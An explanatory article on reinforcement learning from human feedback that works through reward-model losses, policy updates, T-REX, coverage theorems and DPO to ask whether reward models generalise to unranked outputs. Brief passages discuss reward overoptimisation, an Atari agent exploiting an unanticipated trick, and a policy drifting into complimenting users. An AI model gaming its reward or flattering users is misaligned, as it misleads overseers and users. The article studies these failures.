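# How reinforcement learning from ranked preferences generalises to outputs nobody ranked

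## How rankings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare or grade a limited number of these answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and outputs a single number, or score, for any answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, in many small steps, towards answers with higher scores. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT in 2022, and it has been a standard stage in building chat models since.

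During that last stage, the language model keeps writing new answers, and people read few of them, if any. Training therefore relies on predictions of how people would judge the answers, and researchers disagree about how far to trust those predictions. Some argue that a reward model carries the information in the rankings over to new answers. Others argue that a developer can train the language model directly on the rankings and lose nothing. Sceptics reply that predicted scores diverge from real quality once a model has trained against them for long enough.

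The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It defines a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and each answer it produces is called a completion. The number the reward model assigns to a completion is its predicted value. The developers want to model certain people's judgements, and a completion's true value is how good those people would find it if they judged it carefully.

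### The pipeline in order

Most later work follows the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model followed instructions fairly well. It was the starting point for the later stages of training and also the reference policy, the fixed model that the trained policy has to stay close to.

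Contractors then ranked between four and nine completions by quality for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on those rankings. Next, the team took 31,000 prompts with no human labels, had the policy write a completion to each, scored the completions with the reward model, updated the policy, and repeated the process. A developer can repeat the whole cycle, starting with new rankings of the improved policy's output. In this project, though, most of the ranked completions came from early models trained on human-written demonstrations, and only some came from policies that had been through reinforcement learning.

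The main reason to use a reward model is that reinforcement learning takes far too many attempts for a person to judge each one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The reward model supplied the feedback for the rest.

### From an order to a number

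A ranking is an order, and the algorithm needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It assigns every completion y to a prompt x a value r(x, y), and it makes the chance that a judge prefers one completion to another depend only on the difference between their values:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

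The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal values give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. The probability matters because human verdicts are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

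Suppose a contractor ranks three completions in the order A, B, C, and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. The gap between A and B is 0.8, so the model's probability that A beats B is σ(0.8) = 0.69.

Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the verdicts people actually gave come out as probable as possible. For a pair in which people preferred y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser), the loss is

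loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and the developer minimises the average over all pairs. With A preferred to B, the loss is 0.37. Had the contractor preferred B, it would have been 1.17. The strength of the correction to the gap is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual verdict, which is 0.31 if A won and 0.69 if B did. Verdicts that the reward model already predicts well hardly move it, and surprising ones move it a lot.

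The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to a whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of all the completions, then the best of those left, and so on down. For three completions,

P(A, B, C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

In the example, the first factor is 0.61 and the second is 0.71, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.44. With only two completions, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Some developers have trained reward models on this loss. Lambert (2026) names the open Starling models in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

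Ouyang and colleagues used a simpler method, breaking each ranking into all its pairs, six for a ranking of four completions and thirty-six for a ranking of nine. When they shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each completion appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step.

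A reward model can score a completion that was in no ranking because of how developers build it. They take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the score as r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y). Here φ is the network's internal representation of the prompt and completion, a list of 4,096 numbers in a model like LLaMA 7B, and η is a list of weights of the same length. If φ stays fixed, fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between representations. In practice developers usually train the whole network, so φ changes too. In both cases, any text has a representation and therefore gets a score, though that score may not be trustworthy.

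### What rankings leave open and what grades add

Adding 10 to the predicted values of A, B and C changes none of the gaps or probabilities between them, so the loss stays the same. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues put it, comparisons identify only differences in reward. Since people compare completions to the same prompt, a different constant can be added for each prompt without changing the loss. A predicted value of 1.9 for a poem and 0.3 for tax advice therefore does not establish that the poem is better work.

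Developers deal with part of this by convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their reward scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with its contractors' demonstrations. This shift sets one constant for the whole reward model but leaves the separate constant for each prompt undetermined.

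A subtler problem is that a ranking doesn't record how far apart the outputs are. The order A, B, C is the same whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. Bradley-Terry infers the size of each gap from frequencies, so if 69 judges in 100 prefer A to B, the gap must be 0.8. But few datasets contain a hundred verdicts on the same pair. A single verdict, taken alone, sets no limit on the gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The size of the gap then depends on what other, similar pairs show, and on the assumption that human error follows a logistic curve. Christiano and colleagues distrusted that assumption and modified it by supposing that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

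Unlike a ranking, grades record the spacing between outputs and their overall level. For example, a contractor might give A, B and C marks of 6, 5 and 1 out of 7. The natural way to use a grade g is regression, which trains the reward model to minimise the squared error (r(x, y) − g)². This requires no pairs and leaves no free constant in the reward. In an early example of learning from grades, reported by Stiennon and colleagues, Böhm and others learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of a policy trained on an automatic word-overlap measure.

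People use grading scales differently, so one contractor's 5 may be another's 6. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found them easier to give in some domains and they proved just as useful for learning what people wanted. A compromise is to collect the strength of a preference along with its direction. Meta tried this in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that a completion marked 5 had to outscore one marked 2 by more than a completion marked 3 would. According to Lambert, Meta saw diminishing gains from the margin and dropped it for Llama 3, and the most common practice is to discard the strength and keep the order. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a training recipe from Nvidia. One of their datasets scores each pair from −3 to 3, but they removed the ties and trained on the Bradley-Terry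 loss, which ignores the size of the score.

This is a real loss of information, since spacing turns out to matter for the update.

### From a number to an update

Now suppose that the policy writes a fourth completion, D, to the same prompt. Nobody has ranked it. The reward model predicts 1.9, higher than anything the contractor saw. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose too that A, B and C turn up again in the same batch. (In a real run all four would probably be new.)

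The algorithm uses the advantage instead of the raw score. The advantage is the score minus a baseline, and the simplest baseline is the average score of the completions to the same prompt, which is 0.75 for these four values.

| Completion | Ranked by a person? | Predicted value | Advantage | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, first | 1.2 | 0.45 | Up |
| B | Yes, second | 0.4 | −0.35 | Down |
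| C | Yes, third | −0.5 | −1.25 | Down |
| D | No | 1.9 | 1.15 | Up |

In a policy-gradient step, the algorithm computes, for each completion, the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to make that completion more probable. It multiplies each direction by the completion's advantage and adds up the results. A positive advantage makes the completion more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction has a larger effect. D therefore gets the strongest upward push of the four completions, based only on the reward model's score.

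D also affects B. Without D, the average would be 0.37, and B, at 0.4, would be just above it. With D in the batch, B is below the average, so the algorithm makes B less likely. A mistaken score for D would therefore promote D and also change how the algorithm treats completions that a person did judge.

Subtracting the average also removes the constant that rankings leave undetermined. Adding 10 to all four scores raises the average by 10 too, so every advantage stays the same. The spacing between scores still affects the advantages. If B had scored 1.0, with the order unchanged, its advantage would have been positive. Wang and colleagues use an algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), that also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which raises D's from 1.15 to about 1.28. This removes the overall scale of the scores but keeps their relative spacing.

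Left to itself, the algorithm would chase high predicted values wherever they lay. Most RLHF systems restrain it by maximising a penalised objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average predicted value of the completions that the policy π produces. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over completions has moved from that of the reference policy π_ref. A larger β penalises this movement more heavily. In practice, the developer usually applies the penalty to each completion by subtracting β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) from its score. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference policy to produce D, and β is 0.1, D's score falls by 0.23 to 1.67.

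Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps completions from differing too much from those the reward model was trained on. Differing too much risks overoptimisation, where predicted value keeps rising while true value stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues, however, omit the penalty.

Readers of RLHF descriptions easily mistake the critic, or value function, for the reward model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind both the summarisation work and InstructGPT, uses a critic to supply the baseline. At each word of a partial completion, the critic predicts the average score the finished text will receive. It learns from the policy's own recent output, so its targets shift as the policy changes. The reward model learns from human judgements, scores only finished text, and normally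 stays fixed while the policy trains. Part of the confusion arises because Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both started the critic from a copy of the reward model's parameters. A poor critic mostly makes learning noisier or slower, whereas a poor reward model trains the policy towards the wrong answers. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline instead of a critic.

Two related techniques use the same data differently. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n completions and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted value, leaving the policy unchanged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the ranked pairs without a separate reward model, so it never scores a completion like D during training.

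### From Atari to chat models

People had already been training agents by scoring their behaviour for some years, but in simple settings, when Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips lasting a second or two and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for an agent to learn most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks the researchers tried. About an hour was enough for novel behaviours such as a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand.

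Researchers at OpenAI applied the method to text in 2019. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with nearly 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from one task to the full range of tasks that OpenAI's customers requested. Their contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

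Reward models are no longer the only source of reward. Since late 2024, developers have put growing amounts of computation into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs the code that the policy wrote. Such a program does not have to predict anyone's opinion, but it cannot judge whether a condolence letter has the right tone, so developers use both kinds of reward. According to Lambert, the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training mixed checkable reasoning problems with scores from preference-trained reward models. By 2026, several labs were training separate specialist models for different domains and then distilling them into one, which leaves the reward model as one source of reward among many. Some developers also prompt a general language model to judge outputs instead of using a trained reward model, although Lambert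 reports that these judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks for that task.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs and used it in the first stage of reinforcement learning for policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Later stages used automatic checks, including rules for maths and test runs for competitive programming. The team excluded maths and competitive-programming prompts from the first stage because they considered the reward model's scores less reliable than automatic checks in those subjects. In an early experiment, including the maths prompts had lowered results on a benchmark of competition problems by 2%. The first stage still improved the policies' results in maths and code, although it included no prompts from either subject. The team attributes this improvement to shorter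 and less repetitive answers.

The team also drew its prompts from the reward model's own training data, because runs on different kinds of prompts were unstable and some collapsed. The policy was therefore generating new completions for prompts that the reward model had already been trained on, along with people's preferences.

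## The case that a reward model extends rankings to unseen answers

In the worked example, completion D, the one that no contractor had read, got the highest score of the four. Defenders of reward models think that a score like D's can be well founded, and that the purpose of a reward model is to produce such scores.

Proponents argue that a contractor's preference for A over B also bears on other texts, because the qualities behind it, such as a correct date or a rambling introduction, occur in thousands of them. Over many comparisons, training raises the reward model's weights on features that tend to go with winning and lowers those on features that tend to go with losing. A new completion is largely a new combination of familiar features, so the reward model can score it using what it learned from rankings of other completions. The policy can then learn from the scores of its new outputs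 without new labels.

Extending rankings to unseen answers matters because the policy's faults change as it trains. For example, halfway through a run it might start to open every answer with a compliment to the user. The ranked completions came from earlier models that rarely did this. But if some of those completions contained empty pleasantries and tended to rank lower, the reward model can give answers with the new compliments lower scores as soon as they appear.

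The argument depends heavily on the network's internal representation, which has to place texts near each other when people would judge them alike.

### What one comparison does to other scores

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step on one ranked pair changes the score of a completion outside the pair. They studied an explicit reward model, which computes its score from the representation φ and the weights η, and they assumed that φ stays fixed while η changes. The step adds a multiple of the difference between the winner's and the loser's representations to the weights. The score of any other completion y′ to any prompt x′ therefore changes by

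Δr(x′, y′) = α · g · ⟨φ(x′, y′), φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)⟩

Here α is the step size, and g is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual verdict. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score of y′ rises if its representation has a larger inner product with the winner's representation than with the loser's, and falls if it has a smaller one. The words in y′ affect this change only through the representation.

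A simplified representation might have only two numbers, the first for how directly a text answers the question and the second for how much padding it contains. (Real representations have thousands of entries, few with such a clear meaning.) The preferred completion is at (1, 0.2) and the rejected one at (0.2, 1), so the difference is (0.8, −0.8). If all the weights start at zero, the model gives each completion an even chance of being preferred, and g is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the scores change as follows.

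| Completion | Representation | Inner product with (0.8, −0.8) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (1, 0.2) | 0.64 | +0.032 |
| Rejected | (0.2, 1) | −0.64 | −0.032 |
| E, unseen | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.48 | +0.024 |
| F, unseen | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.64 | −0.032 |
| G, unseen | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

E's score rises because E resembles the winner. F's score falls exactly as far as the rejected completion's, although nobody has read F. G's score doesn't change because the comparison was between directness and padding, and G has equal amounts of both, so the verdict provides no evidence about it.

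G keeps the score that the starting weights give it. If both weights had started at 1, the preferred and rejected completions would each have scored 1.2, so the gap between them would still have been zero, and G would have scored 1. G's score affects the policy even though training didn't change it. If the policy writes E, F and G in answer to one prompt, their new scores average slightly below zero, so G has a small positive advantage and becomes a little more likely.

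A single comparison also doesn't show which feature the judge cared about. Perhaps only directness mattered, but the update adjusts the weights for directness and padding equally. Separating their effects takes another pair of answers that are equally direct but differ in padding. With 4,096 entries instead of two, determining every weight takes at least 4,096 comparisons with linearly independent feature differences. If each text instead had its own entry and shared none with other texts, the inner products between different texts would all be zero, and no number of rankings would affect the score of an unseen completion.

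Razin and colleagues also proved that if training continues to the end, the weights settle into the direction that separates the winners from the losers by the widest margin, which in the example is (1, −1). The reward model then correctly ranks every unseen pair that this direction ranks correctly. The proof covers fixed representations and completions one token long (a token is a word or a piece of one). It doesn't establish that this direction ranks unseen pairs correctly, which depends on how the original language model arranged its representations.

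The team tested real networks with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing replies, labelled as preferred, and four disagreeing ones. After training reward models on these, they checked the rankings on paraphrases that used different words. The explicit reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, even though the team had trained the whole network. The widest-margin direction, computed from the training pairs, ranked all of the paraphrased pairs correctly in networks already tuned to follow instructions and about 97% in networks without that tuning.

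However, distinguishing agreement from disagreement is about as easy as such tasks get for a language model. The explicit reward models lost some accuracy when the team trained them on a general chat dataset and tested them on paraphrased or translated answers.

### An early demonstration in games

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) showed with Atari games and simulated robots that an agent trained from rankings could outperform the best behaviour anyone had ranked. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, usually by looking for one under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal. If the demonstrator plays badly, the agent learns to play badly. Brown and colleagues instead looked for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations rank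 above others. This requirement rules out a reward of zero everywhere, under which any demonstration is optimal.

In their method, T-REX, a neural network assigns a reward to each moment of play, and the predicted value of a stretch of play is the sum of those rewards. The team trained the network by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to these sums. For each of eight Atari games, they took twelve full episodes from a partly trained agent and ranked them by the true score. For seven of the games, they then cut the episodes into 6,000 pairs of short clips, gave each clip the rank of its episode, and hid the score and the number of lives from the network. A new agent then trained for 50 million frames on the learned reward alone. T-REX needed only the initial ranking, whereas Christiano and colleagues had needed people to keep comparing clips while the agent trained.

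The agent's scores below are averages from the best of three training runs. The last column shows whether the learned reward tracked the true score on episodes that were better than any in the ranking.

| Game | Best ranked episode | T-REX agent | Did the learned reward extrapolate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | Yes |
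| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | Yes |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | Weakly |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | Poorly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Poorly |

The agent beat the best ranked episode in seven games and more than doubled that episode's score in four of them. It scored nothing in Hero, which the team attributed to poor extrapolation and the game's greater complexity. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long rallies that led to no clear win or loss.

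The most impressive result in the table, on Q*bert, is the weakest evidence for the argument. The learned reward extrapolated poorly in that game, and the agent had found by chance a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. A high final score therefore doesn't prove that the reward model was accurate on new behaviour. The five games in the top rows are better evidence because the team checked the reward model's predictions for them directly.

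When simulated robots had to run forwards, the agent beat the best demonstration with two of the three robot bodies, whatever the quality of the demonstrations. With the third, a four-legged body called Ant, it did worse than the demonstrator once the demonstrations were reasonably good. The team also used demonstrations from novice human players, still ranked by true score, in five Atari games. The agent clearly beat the best human episode in three of them, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

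Nobody can rank condolence letters by a true score. In a more realistic test, crowd workers compared the demonstrations, and their majority verdicts matched the true order 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. The agent still surpassed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate experiment on one of the robots, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

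It is harder to say how much of this carries over to language. The predicted value of an episode was a sum over time, so an agent could exceed every demonstration by doing the same good thing for longer. In most of the Atari games, the team also never paired a late clip from a worse episode with an early clip from a better one, which further favoured rewards that grow as the game goes on. But a summary does not keep improving as you add more of what made an earlier one good. T-REX is best read as showing that extrapolation from rankings is possible in tasks that suit it. Its reward-learning method is still used in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, where *TROFI* (2025) applies it with rankings for only part of the recorded behaviour.

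### Guarantees and coverage

Theorists have tried to establish when the argument must work. Their results depend on coverage, usually measured by the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). This is the trained policy's probability of producing a completion divided by that of the reference policy, which supplied the ranked data. If training makes a kind of completion twenty times as common, the reward model's errors on it count twenty times as much.

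A policy can improve a great deal while staying within what the data cover. Suppose one in twenty of the reference policy's completions is excellent. A policy that wrote only those, in the same proportions, would have a ratio of 20, and the ranked data would contain plenty of examples showing what sets them apart. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee of this kind. Its method learns a reward model from a fixed set of rankings, then trains the policy on its own new completions, many of which start partway through an existing text. With enough data, the resulting policy is about as good, in true value, as any policy the data cover. The theorem is more modest than T-REX's results because it guarantees nothing beyond the covered region. But it is more relevant to chat models, because most of their improvement may well come from doing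 reliably what they previously did only occasionally.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used coverage to separate training with a reward model from direct methods such as DPO. They define two conditions:

- Global coverage: for every possible policy, the ratio stays below a constant C at every completion.
- Local coverage: the ratio stays below a constant C for every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

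Global coverage requires the reference policy to give every string a probability of at least 1/C, because "every possible policy" includes one that always writes the same improbable string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, so C would have to be at least that large.

Song and colleagues prove that, if the reward has a small mean squared error ε on the reference policy's completions and local coverage holds, a policy trained on its own completions with a KL penalty comes within a constant times C√ε of the best achievable value of the penalised objective. For DPO, the bound has the same form but uses the global C, and they prove that no bound is possible without global coverage.

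Their counterexample has three possible completions, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. DPO's loss depends only on completions in the data, so it can fit the first two almost perfectly and still leave some probability over for the third. If the error on the first two is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the policy can give the third completion a probability of 9.5%, although the data contain no example of it. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning would prevent this, because the algorithm computes the penalty on the policy's own samples, and a sample that the reference policy never produces costs an infinite amount. (A real language model gives every string some probability, so in practice the cost is large rather than infinite.)

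The same construction defeats a reward model that can give the third completion an unlimited score. The theorem therefore assumes that scores lie between −R and R, so the KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. This limit is loose, at 100 for scores between −5 and 5 and a β of 0.1.

A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee a small C, as Song and colleagues point out. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can keep it low while moving very far from the reference policy on a minority of its completions. With a KL divergence of only 2, a completion that the policy writes 10% of the time may be about e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as it was under the reference policy, which would make the bound worthless. The theorem shows that local coverage is enough, but a developer can't ensure local coverage just by keeping the KL divergence low.

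Part of the separation comes from applying the KL penalty to fresh samples, which requires no reward model. Song and colleagues tested this by adding such a penalty to DPO. On the Reddit summarisation task, with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and its KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. PPO with a reward model had still done better in a comparable earlier experiment, so the penalty seems to account for some but not all of the advantage.

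Coverage can also change during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, a theoretical paper presented in 2026, analyses a version of DPO that keeps learning from preferences over the policy's current completions. With large enough batches, each update improves the coverage of the next round of data. This is a good reason to collect new labels, but it doesn't help a reward model trained only on the old ones.

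Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, object that earlier guarantees need more coverage than high-dimensional data usually offer, and that they assume policy optimisation is exact. Their own analysis relies on algorithmic stability, which means that the trained policy would change very little if the developer swapped one training prompt for another. Such a policy cannot have adapted to the peculiarities of its prompts, so it should do about as well on new ones. From this property they derive a bound on the gap between the trained policy and the best one. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it.

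The result depends on a condition the team calls feature coverage. The representations of completions to the training prompts vary along certain directions, and any other completion's representation must lie almost entirely within those directions. The part left over must shrink at least as fast as 1/n as prompts accumulate. In the two-number example, if training completions varied only along (1, −1), then E at (0.9, 0.3) would split into a covered part (0.3, −0.3) and a leftover part (0.6, 0.6), while all of G would be left over. Feature coverage is a weaker requirement than having seen every kind of completion, since new texts may combine old features freely.

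The theorem supports only half of the argument about rankings, though. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward of every completion is available during training, and their analysis includes no rankings. They show that a policy trained on a correct reward also improves on new prompts, but not that a reward learned from rankings is correct on new completions. They also assume that the true reward is linear in fixed features, and they tested their predictions only in simulations with up to 32 dimensions. For stochastic gradient ascent, the method closest to practice, their bound needs about n⁴ steps to reach the 1/√n rate, where n is the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, that is a trillion steps. Real runs generalise after far fewer, so the theory does not yet explain why they work as well as they do.

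### Which assumptions a developer can check

Developers can easily bound the scores by clipping or normalising them, which Song and colleagues describe as standard practice. The KL divergence is also easy to estimate, by sampling completions from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio. The largest ratio is harder to determine because it is a maximum over all completions, and a completion outside the sample could have a larger ratio than any in it.

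A developer can partly check the reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's completions by holding back some rankings and counting how many the model predicts correctly. The check is only partial because the theorems concern the model's error in estimating true value, which nobody observes. Held-out rankings are a noisy substitute for true value, since contractors often disagree.

If the representations are fixed, a developer can test feature coverage directly. The developer takes the differences between the representations of ranked completions and measures how much of a new completion's representation lies outside their span. A large remainder suggests that the score depends on the starting weights rather than on any ranking. The test can't detect qualities that people care about but the network doesn't represent. People may also disagree with the score of a completion that lies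 entirely within the span, because true value need not be linear in the features. If the representations change during training, the measurement describes only the finished reward model.

The argument still depends on the assumption that features associated with winning among the ranked completions are also associated with winning among the new ones. No calculation on the old data can confirm this, so the developer has to ask people to judge some of the policy's new completions, then compare their judgements with the predicted values. A few hundred such judgements would cost little compared with the tens of thousands of comparisons in a typical dataset. The developer needs at least some of these new labels to find out whether the policy's updates were sound, even though the policy can update without them.

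## The case that training the policy directly on the rankings loses nothing

Unless people judge new completions, a reward model can draw only on the old rankings and the language model it was built from. The policy can learn from the same rankings, and it usually starts from much the same network. Advocates of direct training therefore argue that the reward model is unnecessary, and that developers should fit the policy to the rankings and avoid the extra networks, constant sampling and unstable runs of reinforcement learning.

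The best-known way to train the policy directly on the rankings is DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same penalised objective that reinforcement learning maximises. Under the paper's assumptions, DPO has the same solution as two-stage training, in which the developer fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it.

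### From the penalised objective to a loss on rankings

The objective is the average predicted value minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. If the policy can be any probability distribution at all, one formula gives the best policy for a reward r:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The formula multiplies each completion's reference probability by a factor that grows with its value. Dividing by Z(x) then makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, rewrite the objective for a single prompt in terms of π_r. It becomes

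β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_r.

Suppose that completions A, B and C from earlier, with predicted values of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, are the only possible answers to the prompt, and that β is 1.

| Completion | Reference probability | Predicted value | Best probability | β log(π_r / π_ref) |
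|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.5 | 0.11 | −0.96 |

A's probability doubles, but B remains the most likely answer because the reference policy produced it so often. With a weaker penalty, such as a β of 0.1, A's probability would be 99.9%.

With three possible answers, this is easy arithmetic. For a language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible completion, which nobody can compute. Reinforcement learning gets around the problem by sampling. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

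r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last column of the table shows the first term on the right. Each entry is 0.46 below the predicted value, and that 0.46 is β log Z(x), which is the same for every completion to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two completions to one prompt, so the unknown constant cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log(π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

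For A and B the gap is still 0.8 and the probability is still 0.69, but the formula now contains only the probabilities of two policies. The remaining step is to replace π_r with the policy π that the developer wants to train, and to choose its parameters so that people's actual verdicts come out as probable as possible. For one ranked pair, this gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

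This is the usual reward-model loss, with the policy's implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), in place of the score. The same substitution works in the Plackett-Luce model for whole rankings. Training needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to completions people have already ranked, so the developer doesn't need to run a critic or sample new completions.

Each DPO step pushes the preferred output's probability up and the rejected one's down. As in reward-model training, the push is stronger when the current implicit reward gave the observed ranking a lower probability. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

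Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, restricting the reward to the form β log(π / π_ref) doesn't rule out any preferences. Adding a constant to the reward for each prompt changes neither the rankings it predicts nor the best policy. For any reward function, one choice of that constant makes Z(x) equal to 1, which gives the reward exactly the DPO form.

DPO also gives an implicit reward to completion D, which nobody ranked. Training on other pairs changes parameters that also determine D's probability, so D's probability and implicit reward change too. Rafailov and colleagues took policies trained on Reddit summaries and tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for a PPO policy, even though the PPO policy had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts. They called this initial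 evidence and left open how well DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward model.

### Why sampling adds no human judgement

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, put the argument in more general terms, using a theorem from information theory called the data-processing inequality. It states that a calculation on some data cannot contain more information about the source of the data than the data did. Here the source is people's preferences, the data are the rankings, and the calculation is reward-model training:

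I(preferences; reward model) ≤ I(preferences; rankings)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality also applies to later steps. When the policy generates D and the reward model scores it 1.9, that score is a further calculation on the same rankings. Scoring another million samples would add no human judgments. If a contractor read D and disliked it, that would be new information.

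Swamy and colleagues add that sampling isn't strictly necessary. Given a reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy by working backwards from finished texts to their first words. That calculation is far too large to do, so in practice researchers sample instead.

Applying the inequality requires counting everything that goes into the reward model, including what its network learned before training on any rankings. A reward model built on a larger language model than the policy, or trained on additional comparisons, can contain information that the policy's own network and rankings lack. The argument applies most clearly when both models start from the same network and train on the same rankings.

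### When both routes reach the same policy

Having no more information doesn't by itself mean ending up with the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove two theorems about when that happens.

Their first theorem replaces the reference policy in the reinforcement-learning stage with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The theorem assumes exact optimisation, meaning that each stage of training finds the true optimum. It also assumes that the reward model and the policy have matching model classes, where a model class is the set of functions a network can represent by varying its parameters. The classes match if every available reward function is the log-probability of some available policy, and the log-probability of every available policy is an available reward function.

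The proof is short. Since the classes match, the reward function that best fits the rankings is log π̂ for some policy π̂, and π̂ is also the policy that direct training would choose. Reinforcement learning then maximises

E[log π̂(y|x)] + entropy of π = −KL(π ‖ π̂)

The maximum is zero, at π = π̂, so the second stage undoes the first and returns the policy that direct training would have found in one stage. This holds for any number of rankings, however poorly they cover the possible completions.

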